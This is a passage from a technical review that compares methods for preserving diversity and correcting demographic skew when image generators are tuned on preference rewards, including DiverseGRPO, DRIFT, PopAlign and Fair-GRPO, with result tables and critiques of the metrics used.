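Shekhar and colleagues tested the term on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO and two related methods, D3PO and SPO, which apply preferences to individual denoising steps. For each of 500 prompts, they compared a first image with ten others. The table shows the average pixel difference (RMSE) and structural similarity (SSIM). Higher RMSE and lower SSIM mean more varied images.

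| Generator | Pixel difference | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.375 | 0.210 |
| Diffusion-DPO | 0.374 | 0.241 |
| Diffusion-DPO with self-entropy | 0.430 | 0.206 |
| D3PO | 0.246 | 0.419 |
| D3PO with self-entropy | 0.305 | 0.318 |
| SPO | 0.445 | 0.167 |
| SPO with self-entropy | 0.438 | 0.158 |

The results are mixed. D3PO lost a lot of variety, and the self-entropy term recovered part of it. Diffusion-DPO lost hardly any pixel difference even without the term. With SPO, the term slightly reduced pixel difference, although the results section describes gains on every diversity metric. The more careful conclusion describes minimal improvement with SPO on two pixel-based measures.

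Pixel measures are also a poor measure of variety in the people depicted. Two pictures of the same man, one at noon and one at night, differ in almost every pixel. SPO without the entropy term scored as more varied than the base model, perhaps because it increased contrast. Two other measures in the study are even less relevant because they calculate the entropy of brightness values within a single image, so a thousand copies of one detailed portrait would score well.

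A user study with ten participants gives somewhat better support. Participants saw a reference image and three others for the same prompt, and rated the versions with the entropy term at least 6% higher on diversity.

The term raised SPO's average PickScore, a measure of predicted quality, from 20.92 to 21.30, which corresponds to a 59% chance that a user would prefer the new image. Training also stayed stable for longer and produced fewer of the distorted images that otherwise appeared while the reward kept rising.

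### Diversity bonuses without an entropy term

Two other methods reward an image for being different from the rest of its group. Neither has an entropy term in its objective.

*DiverseGRPO* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) rewards pictures for being unusual within their group, which a reward model can't do because it scores each picture alone. The method uses DreamSim, a model of human similarity judgments, to measure how different the pictures look, and sorts them into clusters. Each picture receives a bonus of √(N/n), where N is the number of pictures in the group and n the number in its cluster. In a group of 24, a picture in a cluster of 18 gets 1.15 and one in a cluster of 6 gets 2.

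This works much like an entropy bonus on clusters. If q_k is the share of pictures in cluster k, the average bonus is Σ √q_k, which is highest when all clusters are the same size. The method would therefore push toward an even gender split if the clusters happened to separate men from women, but it would balance the settings instead if they separated indoor scenes from outdoor ones.

The second part of DiverseGRPO protects diversity in the early denoising steps. Liu, Huang and colleagues found that about 66% of the diversity change occurs in the first third of the steps. The usual KL penalty is weakest there because its formula divides by the size of the noise. DiverseGRPO removes that division and applies the penalty only to the first four steps. Since the early steps also determine apparent gender, this part is more clearly connected to who appears in the images than the cluster bonus is.

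When Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium was tuned on PickScore, diversity measured by DreamSim was 18.8% higher than with Flow-GRPO, at about the same image quality. On BeyondFID, which compares the tuned generator's images with the base model's, the gain was up to 171.4% according to the text, but 184% when calculated from the published table. The gains on FLUX were smaller, at 13.9% on DreamSim and 38.2% on BeyondFID.

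These percentages overstate the method's benefit because the baseline had no KL penalty. Liu, Huang and colleagues left it out because it slowed the improvement in quality too much for a direct comparison. The gains are therefore relative to a generator with very little protection against collapse, and they don't show how much of the base model's variety survived. The cluster bonus also used DreamSim, so the DreamSim result isn't an independent test of the method.

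Liu, Li and colleagues later filled part of this gap by comparing DiverseGRPO with their own method, DRIFT, and with the base models. The table gives DreamSim diversity after tuning on PickScore.

| Generator | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| GRPO | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| DiverseGRPO | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| DRIFT | 0.57 | 0.47 |

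Both methods did better than a weak KL penalty, but neither came close to the base model. DRIFT recovered about half of the lost diversity on the older generator and a third on the newer one. However, DRIFT trains on DreamSim distances, and it did less well on a different measure, the Vendi score. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, that score fell from 79.0 to 36.9 with GRPO and was 44.9 with DRIFT, so DRIFT recovered only about a fifth of the drop.

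DRIFT makes three changes to training. It adds random noise to the numerical form of the prompt, gives each picture a bonus for its average DreamSim distance from the others in its group, and trains only on a subset of pictures that look alike. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it generates 16 pictures per prompt and trains on 8. Although the method aims at diversity, it selects similar pictures to drop those with extreme scores, which would otherwise pull the generator strongly in one direction. In the paper's tests, training on the selected 8 preserved more variety than training on all 16 (0.58 against 0.47 on DreamSim).

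For pictures of people, this selection could backfire by leaving out the less common group. If 12 of the 16 pictures show men and 4 show women, and DreamSim places the women apart from the men, all 8 selected pictures might show men. The update would then contain no direct signal about women. Liu, Li and colleagues trained the older generator on 45 kinds of animals and the newer one on objects and scenes, so their experiments could not have revealed this effect.

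The DRIFT paper also offers a proof that the diversity bonus leaves the optimal generator unchanged. That would be odd for a remedy, because without a strong penalty the optimal generator is a collapsed one. The standard result behind the proof requires the extra term to vanish at the end of the process. In DRIFT, the entire bonus is the diversity of the finished image, so it does not vanish and the objective changes, which is presumably why the method helps.

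### Sampling with the base model first

Annealed importance guidance, from Jena and colleagues, leaves training alone. It runs both the base model and the tuned model during generation and mixes their predictions:

prediction = γ(t)·base model + (1 − γ(t))·tuned model

The base model's weight, γ(t), which is unrelated to the γ in SEE-DPO, falls from 1 at pure noise to 0 at the finished image. In the schedule that Jena and colleagues used for their example images, the base model has 75% of the weight halfway through, so it determines most of the composition and the tuned model mainly adds finishing details. Users can adjust the schedule without retraining, whereas each new KL weight in the same study required 32 GPU-hours of training.

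Jena and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 and SDXL on PickScore and HPS v2, then compared annealed guidance with KL penalties and with shrinking the tuned add-on weights. Annealed guidance gave the best balance of reward and coverage of the base model's images, by a clear margin with PickScore and a smaller one with HPS v2. In a study with more than 1,500 votes, the 36 participants also preferred it to the fully tuned model for diversity and quality.

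Annealed guidance has the strongest theoretical case of the methods in this section for preserving the mix of people, because apparent gender is settled while the image is still very noisy. But it can only preserve the mix the base model already produces. Li and colleagues found 6 women in 100 SDXL pictures of doctors, and annealed guidance on SDXL should stay near that figure. The tuned model could still change a face in the later steps. Jena and colleagues assume that every kind of image in the base model has a high-scoring version nearby, which they consider reasonable for changes of style but less so for changes of content. If a reward model scores one group of people well below another, the nearest high-scoring version of a picture might show a person from a different group.

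### Did anyone count the people?

None of these five papers reports the race, gender or age of the people in its images, so they do not show whether any of the methods reduces demographic narrowing.

| Method | Entropy objective? | How its developers measured variety | Race, gender or age? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perc-EC, Perc-VC | Yes, in an encoder's features | Feature distances, Vendi scores, user study | No |
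| SEE-DPO | Yes, for each denoising step | Pixel and structural differences, entropy within images, user study | No |
| DiverseGRPO | No, bonus for small clusters | DreamSim, structural similarity, comparison with base images | No |
| DRIFT | No, bonus for distance from the group | DreamSim, CLIP distances, recall, Vendi scores | No |
| Annealed importance guidance | No, mixes two models | Coverage of base images, user study | No |

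Some of the papers print portraits, and these look more varied than the baseline's. Tan and colleagues list identity, pose, background and lighting among the things an ideal method should preserve. Liu, Huang and colleagues show results for "A photo of a beautiful young woman, cute", where Flow-GRPO gave nearly the same expression and viewpoint each time. That prompt fixes gender and approximate age, so we can't tell from the samples whether the range of either would have narrowed. A handful of chosen pictures is also far too few to estimate a group's share.

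Shekhar and colleagues suggest that more diverse generation could help correct bias, and Liu, Li and colleagues warn that a biased reward model could entrench stereotypes. They recommend that developers report fairness as well as diversity, but their own results include no fairness metrics.

If tuning narrows the mix of people partly through a general collapse toward a few pictures, a method that prevents the collapse should preserve some of that mix. How much it preserves depends on whether the encoder's features differ substantially from one person to another. Tan and colleagues give a slight change in eye size as an example of a detail that matters little to the meaning of a portrait. Differences between faces may change the features much less than replacing an office with a beach, so the generator could get most of its bonus by varying the scenery.

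The missing test would take little extra work, because Tan and colleagues have already generated 8,500 images with each method, 100 for every prompt. For prompts that show a person and leave gender open, 100 images are enough to estimate the share of women with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Classifying those images by gender for the base model, Flow-GRPO and Perc-EC would show whether the recovered variety extends to the people depicted.

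## Corrections aimed directly at demographic skew

Other corrections explicitly target race, gender or attractiveness. Developers can apply them to the preference data, the reward model or the generator.

### Changing the preference data

One option is to change which pictures the reward model is trained to score higher. Cai and colleagues built two reward models, one trained on pairs where the man was always preferred and the other on pairs where the woman was. The second was meant as a correction, because the video generator they started from showed about 90% men.

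Tuning on it moved the videos in the intended direction for all seven ethnic groups. The share of men fell from 86% to 55% for East Asian people, the most even result, and from 89% to 70% for Black people, the least even. The main results for the two purpose-built models cover only gender, so they do not show how the correction affected ethnic variety or video quality.

Cai and colleagues chose not to train a neutral reward model, arguing that it would reinforce the generator's existing skew. In theory, when training includes a KL penalty, a reward that scores both groups equally would preserve the skew rather than reinforce it, because the base model's split is unchanged at the optimum. Without the penalty, training can still drift toward the majority.

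A reward that always favors women has a different weakness, because it can push the generator past an even split. Cai and colleagues suggest mixing pairs that favor men with pairs that favor women until the tuned generator is balanced, but did not test any mixtures. The right mixture would also depend on the generator, since a mixture that corrects a generator showing 90% men would overcorrect one showing 55%.

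Developers could also collect different preferences, which Mannering and colleagues consider a more durable remedy than adjusting scores afterward. Raters in their study favored attractive faces less when they ranked pictures by fidelity than when they ranked them by aesthetic preference. The researchers did not train reward models on the two sets of rankings, so it is unknown how much of the difference would carry over to a generator.

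### Removing demographic directions from a reward model

*Neutral Reward Filtering for Fair Offline-to-Online Diffusion Alignment* describes a correction that changes what information the reward model can use, without changing the preference data. A CLIP-based reward model turns a picture into a list of numbers, its feature vector φ. In simplified form, the score is w·φ, where the vector w comes from the prompt. If φ differs consistently between pictures of men and women along some direction, and w has a component in that direction, the two groups get different average scores.

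The method finds such directions with a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the features of labeled pictures. For gender, a typical probe estimates

P(man) = σ(v·φ + b)

where σ is the logistic function and training sets v and b. Dividing v by its length gives a direction u of length 1. Orthogonal projection then removes the part of the features that lies along u:

φ′ = φ − (u·φ)·u

For race, which requires several directions, the standard formula is φ′ = (I − UUᵀ)φ, where I is the identity matrix and the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors with the same span as the directions the probe found.

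An invented example with only two features shows the effect. Let u be (0.6, 0.8) and w be (3, 1).

| Picture | Features | Part along u | Score | Filtered features | Filtered score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man | (2, 1) | 2 | 7.0 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 |
| Woman | (1.4, 0.2) | 1 | 4.4 | (0.8, −0.6) | 1.8 |

The gap of 2.6 disappears because the two pictures differed only along u. If one picture were also sharper, and sharpness changed the features in a direction perpendicular to u, that difference would remain. Real feature vectors have hundreds of dimensions, so removing a few preserves most of the information.

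The filter also removes anything that overlaps with the demographic direction. For example, if women in the labeled pictures usually appear in soft light, the probe may learn a direction that combines gender with lighting. Projecting out that direction would then also weaken the reward for soft light.

Developers need demographic labels only to train the probe, not during tuning, and the filter works with both DPO and GRPO. In tests on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, it restored most of the race and gender entropy lost during tuning. The abstract reports that prompt-following and quality were maintained across reward models, but it gives no figures for the recovery or for any loss in prompt-following or quality, so the size of the recovery is unclear. For example, if tuning had cut gender entropy from 0.90 to 0.60 bits, the less common gender's share would have fallen from 32% to 15%. Restoring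 most of the lost entropy could raise that share to anywhere between about 21% and 32%.

Scores from other reward models are also weaker evidence of quality than human ratings, because those models can have demographic preferences of their own.

A linear filter can miss preferences that depend on a combination of traits. Suppose a reward model scores short hair higher on men and lower on women. Men and women might have the same average score, yet tuning would still favor short-haired men and long-haired women. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports a similar limit in language reward models. Projection reduced biases related to an answer's length, position and expressed uncertainty, but other errors did not fit a single direction well.

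The filter also can't prevent collapse to one picture per prompt, and entropy pooled over all prompts can stay high despite such a collapse. The restored entropy is therefore more meaningful if it was calculated within each prompt, which the abstract does not specify.

### Adjusting scores for attractiveness

Mannering and colleagues leave the reward model's features alone and correct its final score. Their method uses a classifier's estimate of attractiveness, A, which runs from 0 to 1, to turn the original score S into an adjusted score:

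Ŝ = S + β₀·A + β₁

If β₀ is −2, a face rated 0.8 loses 1.6 points and a face rated 0.2 loses 0.4. The constant β₁ shifts every score equally, so it does not affect which picture ranks higher. The method chooses both constants to minimize

‖S − Ŝ‖² + λ·I(A; Ŝ)

The first term penalizes changes to the scores. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the adjusted score, which is zero when they are independent. The weight λ sets the balance between the two terms.

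The researchers fitted the constants on 1,000 portraits from each generator and tested them on another 9,000. The correlation between attractiveness and HPSv3 scores fell from 0.33 to 0.09 for portraits from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Attractiveness accounted for about 11% of the variation in those scores before the adjustment and less than 1% afterward. Across all 20 combinations of five generators and four reward models, the average correlation fell from 0.22 to 0.05.

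Mannering and colleagues conclude that removing the bias from reward models is tractable. However, their evidence comes from scoring finished pictures, and they don't report tuning a generator on the adjusted score. Tuning would be a harder test because the attractiveness classifier would become part of the reward. The generator could learn to make faces that the reward model scores highly but the classifier wrongly rates as unattractive. The classifier matched human labels on only 81% of real photographs, so such errors probably exist.

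The correction might also become inaccurate during optimization, because Mannering and colleagues fitted a straight line to ordinary portraits and optimization can push faces far beyond that range. They call the method a partial remedy and acknowledge that it inherits the classifier's biases.

### Preferences over sets of images

A single picture of a male doctor is not skewed, so choosing between individual pictures or scoring them cannot directly express a preference for a mixed group. Li and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with PopAlign, which trains a generator on preferred and rejected sets of images.

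The researchers started with 300 prompts that mentioned no gender or race, such as one for a botanist cataloging plants. SDXL made 100 pictures from each prompt, and these formed the rejected sets. SDXL almost never produced a balanced set from a neutral prompt, so for the preferred sets the researchers added words such as "female" or "Asian male" to the prompts and made 10 pictures from each version. They then checked the pictures with a classifier and a face detector and dropped unclear cases, such as astronauts in helmets.

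Training on whole sets at once would require too much computation, so PopAlign uses an approximation that handles one picture at a time. For each picture x, it maximizes

log σ(±β·[log(p(x)/p_base(x)) − μ])

The sign is positive for a picture from a preferred set and negative for one from a rejected set. The term μ is the average log ratio in the training batch. For diffusion models, the method compares single denoising steps instead of whole images.

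The set still matters because it determines how often each group appears among the preferred and rejected images. Only 6% of SDXL's doctors were women, so if half the people in the preferred set are women, their share is 44 percentage points higher there than in the rejected set. Early training will therefore push strongly toward women, even though both sets include pictures of men.

Li and colleagues also tested PopAlign on a simple distribution with three peaks, which held about 67%, 24% and 9% of the probability. The largest peak represented an overrepresented group, the smallest an underrepresented group, and the middle one unrelated content such as trees. The fine-tuning data omitted the middle peak. PopAlign balanced the two groups and kept the unrelated content. Ordinary fine-tuning on the preferred examples also balanced the groups but lost the unrelated content. PopAlign's use of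 rejected examples and its comparison with the base model therefore seem to help preserve content missing from the fine-tuning data.

On SDXL, PopAlign reduced the gender discrepancy score by 0.233 and the race discrepancy score by 0.408, with comparable image quality. But balanced counts don't guarantee varied depictions within each group. The preferred images came from prompts that named a group, so the generator could learn any stereotyped clothing or settings in those images and reproduce them for neutral prompts.

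A related method builds an even split into the loss itself. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On Fairness of Unified Multimodal Large Language Model for Image Generation*, worked with models that use one language model to produce both text and images. Their loss compares the odds of generating two training pictures that show different groups:

log[1 + (σ(log odds ratio) − ½)²]

The loss is zero when the two pictures are equally likely and grows when either becomes more likely, whichever group it shows. In VILA-U, fine-tuning on balanced pictures and then training with this loss together reduced measured gender bias by 72%. However, equal odds for particular pictures do not ensure equal shares for groups, because a model that can draw men in many more ways than women can still draw men more often.

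### Rewarding underrepresented groups during training

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, introduced Fair-GRPO, which counts groups as the generator produces them. For each prompt, it generates N images and uses a classifier to count how many people, N_k, belong to each category k. The basic reward for an image in that category is

log((N − N_k) / N_k)

apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If 18 of 24 pictures show men, each picture of a man gets −1.10 and each picture of a woman gets +1.10. At 12 and 12, both rewards are zero. If women become the majority, the signs reverse, so this reward pushes back toward parity where a fixed preference for women would overshoot.

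For age and race, which have more than two categories, the method subtracts the average reward across categories so that an even split again gives zero. It then limits extreme values and adds the rewards for gender, age and race. Training also includes a KL penalty. The reward still depends on what the generator produces, so if all 24 pictures show men, none can receive the reward for showing a woman.

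Chen and colleagues measured variety with normalized entropy, which is entropy divided by its maximum, so it ranges from 0 to 1. They combined the values for gender, age and race with a geometric mean, which is low if any of the three is low. One score covers neutral portrait prompts. The other covers prompts with descriptors such as "professional", "poor" or "aggressive", and uses the 10th percentile to focus on the most skewed cases. The fairness index is the geometric mean of these two scores.

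| Generator | Neutral prompts | Most skewed descriptors | Fairness index | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.208 |
| Same, with Fair-GRPO | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.79 | 0.207 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.212 |
| Same, fine-tuned on a face dataset | 0.76 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.202 |
| Same, with Fair-GRPO | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.212 |

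These large gains came with little apparent loss in quality. Judging by average PickScores on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, users would choose the original generator's pictures over Fair-GRPO's only about 51% of the time, and over those from the version fine-tuned on faces about 74% of the time. The aesthetic score fell from 5.79 to 5.76 with Fair-GRPO. Chen and colleagues give this drop as 0.0019 in the text, but their table implies 0.03, which is still small.

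They also say that the fairness rewards consistently improved how well pictures matched the prompts, but their own test results are less consistent. The CLIP score, which measures this match, rose slightly from 0.2288 to 0.2317 with all three rewards, but fell to 0.2253 with the gender reward alone.

The fairness gains are less certain than they appear in the table, because the same classifier supplied the reward and measured the result. Chen and colleagues tested on new prompts, which rules out simple memorization. But the generator could still have learned to produce details that change the classifier's answer without changing how people would perceive the person. On 518 generated pictures, the classifier was right about gender 98% of the time, age 95% and race 92%, but those pictures came from generators that had not been trained using its rewards. Having people label pictures from before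 and after Fair-GRPO would give an independent check.

Their tests of other generators also show that neutral portraits are not enough to judge a generator by. SDXL had the highest score of eight generators for neutral prompts (0.82) but one of the lowest for the most skewed descriptors (0.29). A generator can show a varied mix of "people" and still show the same kind of person in a given role, which fits SDXL's skewed pictures of doctors.

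Fair-GRPO and PopAlign both reduced skew in existing generators. Neither experiment tested whether the correction persists after later tuning on a reward such as HPS v2.0, or how well it works when a developer optimizes for balance and human preference at once. Neutral Reward Filtering therefore tests the problem of entropy lost to preference tuning more directly, although Fair-GRPO has more detailed published results.

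### Which mix of people should a generator aim for?

The methods also have different targets. Neutral Reward Filtering is designed to keep the reward from changing the base model's demographic mix, while PopAlign and Fair-GRPO are designed to produce equal shares of each group. A third possible target is the makeup of a local population or workforce.

The base model's mix is hard to defend as a goal for a finished product, because a perfect correction would restore SDXL's almost entirely male doctors. The base mix also doesn't necessarily reflect the training data. Cai and colleagues examined videos of the 42 activities they studied in WebVid-10M, a training dataset for their base generators, and found slightly more women than men, but the base generators ModelScope and VideoCrafter-2 showed about 74% and 88% men.

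Parity avoids treating an existing imbalance as correct, but the result depends on the list of categories. Li and colleagues used six racial groups, and Cai and colleagues used seven. Chen and colleagues used five, after merging Middle Eastern and Latino people into "Others" because annotators and classifiers had trouble telling them apart from other groups.

| Category list | Equal share for White people | Combined share for Middle Eastern and Latino people |
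|---|---|---|
| Five groups (Chen and colleagues) | 20% | 20% |
| Six groups (Li and colleagues) | 17% | 33% |
| Seven groups (Cai and colleagues) | 14% | 29% |

Equal shares by age can also be unrealistic. Chen and colleagues group people as under 30, 30 to 59, or 60 and older. For a prompt such as "a surgeon", equal shares would make a third of the people younger than 30, although surgical training takes many years.

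Matching population figures would make pictures more realistic, but it could also reproduce unequal access to certain jobs. A group that makes up 1% of the population would appear in about one picture in 100. Developers would also have to decide which population to use for a generator with users in many countries. They could use prompt rewriting to set different targets by location, but a single set of weights has only one default for each prompt.

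Chen and colleagues say their reward can work with any target distribution, but an unequal target would require a different measure of success. If the target is 30% women, a generator that meets it exactly has a normalized gender entropy of 0.88, while one that shows 50% women scores the maximum of 1. The KL divergence from the target would be a better measure because it is zero when the generator matches the target.

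Cai and colleagues argue that equitable representation depends on context and that developers should consult the communities affected. The experiments show that developers need to state a target before they can say whether a correction worked, but these results can't settle what the target should be.

### Specific requests, historical scenes and groups of people

A correction for neutral prompts shouldn't change what happens when a user asks for a particular group. In the two-feature example above, the filtered reward gives the man and the woman the same score for any prompt, even "a female doctor", so it could no longer reward the generator for getting the gender right. Applying the filter only to prompts that leave gender open would avoid this, but the system would first have to identify those prompts reliably.

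The attractiveness adjustment has the same problem. Mannering and colleagues want attractiveness to affect the score only when the prompt asks for it, but their formula does not include the prompt, so it would subtract points from an attractive face even if the user had requested one. Fair-GRPO's reward would similarly penalize correct pictures of women for the prompt "a female doctor" if its training included such prompts.

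Historical scenes are harder to identify because the prompt can limit who should appear without naming a group. "The signers of the U.S. Declaration of Independence" mentions neither race nor gender, but all of the signers were White men, so a picture with equal shares of each group would be wrong. Chen and colleagues tested Fair-GRPO on portraits of one person with simple backgrounds, so their results do not show whether training for balance also affects historical scenes.

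DisCo makes the people within one image look different from one another. This helps when a generator gives everyone in a crowd nearly the same face, but it does not guarantee demographic variety across images. For example, if every picture for the prompt "four doctors" showed four clearly different White men of about 40, demographic entropy would be zero. A generator could also show a balanced demographic mix over 100 single portraits and still repeat one face whenever a prompt asks for a group.

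### Attributes without labels

These corrections protect only the attributes their developers choose to label. Filtering out race and gender might not stop tuning from making people younger or thinner, since some reward models also favor those traits. Fair-GRPO includes age but not weight, disability or differences in skin tone within a racial group.

Balancing each labeled attribute separately can also hide missing combinations. If a set is half White women and half Black men, gender and race are each split evenly between two groups, but the set includes no Black women. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose measuring entropy over combinations of attributes. Their two genders, three age groups and five racial groups would make 30 combinations, so each prompt would need many more pictures for a reliable count.

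General diversity methods do not need such labels and might preserve variety in attributes that nobody thought to list. But their developers did not report the race, gender or age of the people shown, so it is unclear from the available results whether these methods preserve demographic variety better or worse than the targeted corrections.

The targeted methods also differ in how much they rely on classifiers. Cai and colleagues took their gender labels from the prompts that produced the pictures, and Neutral Reward Filtering uses labels only to train its probe. Fair-GRPO uses a classifier throughout training, which gives the generator the most opportunity to exploit the classifier's errors. Because the classifier must label each person as a man or a woman, the reward also can't encourage androgynous or non-binary depictions.
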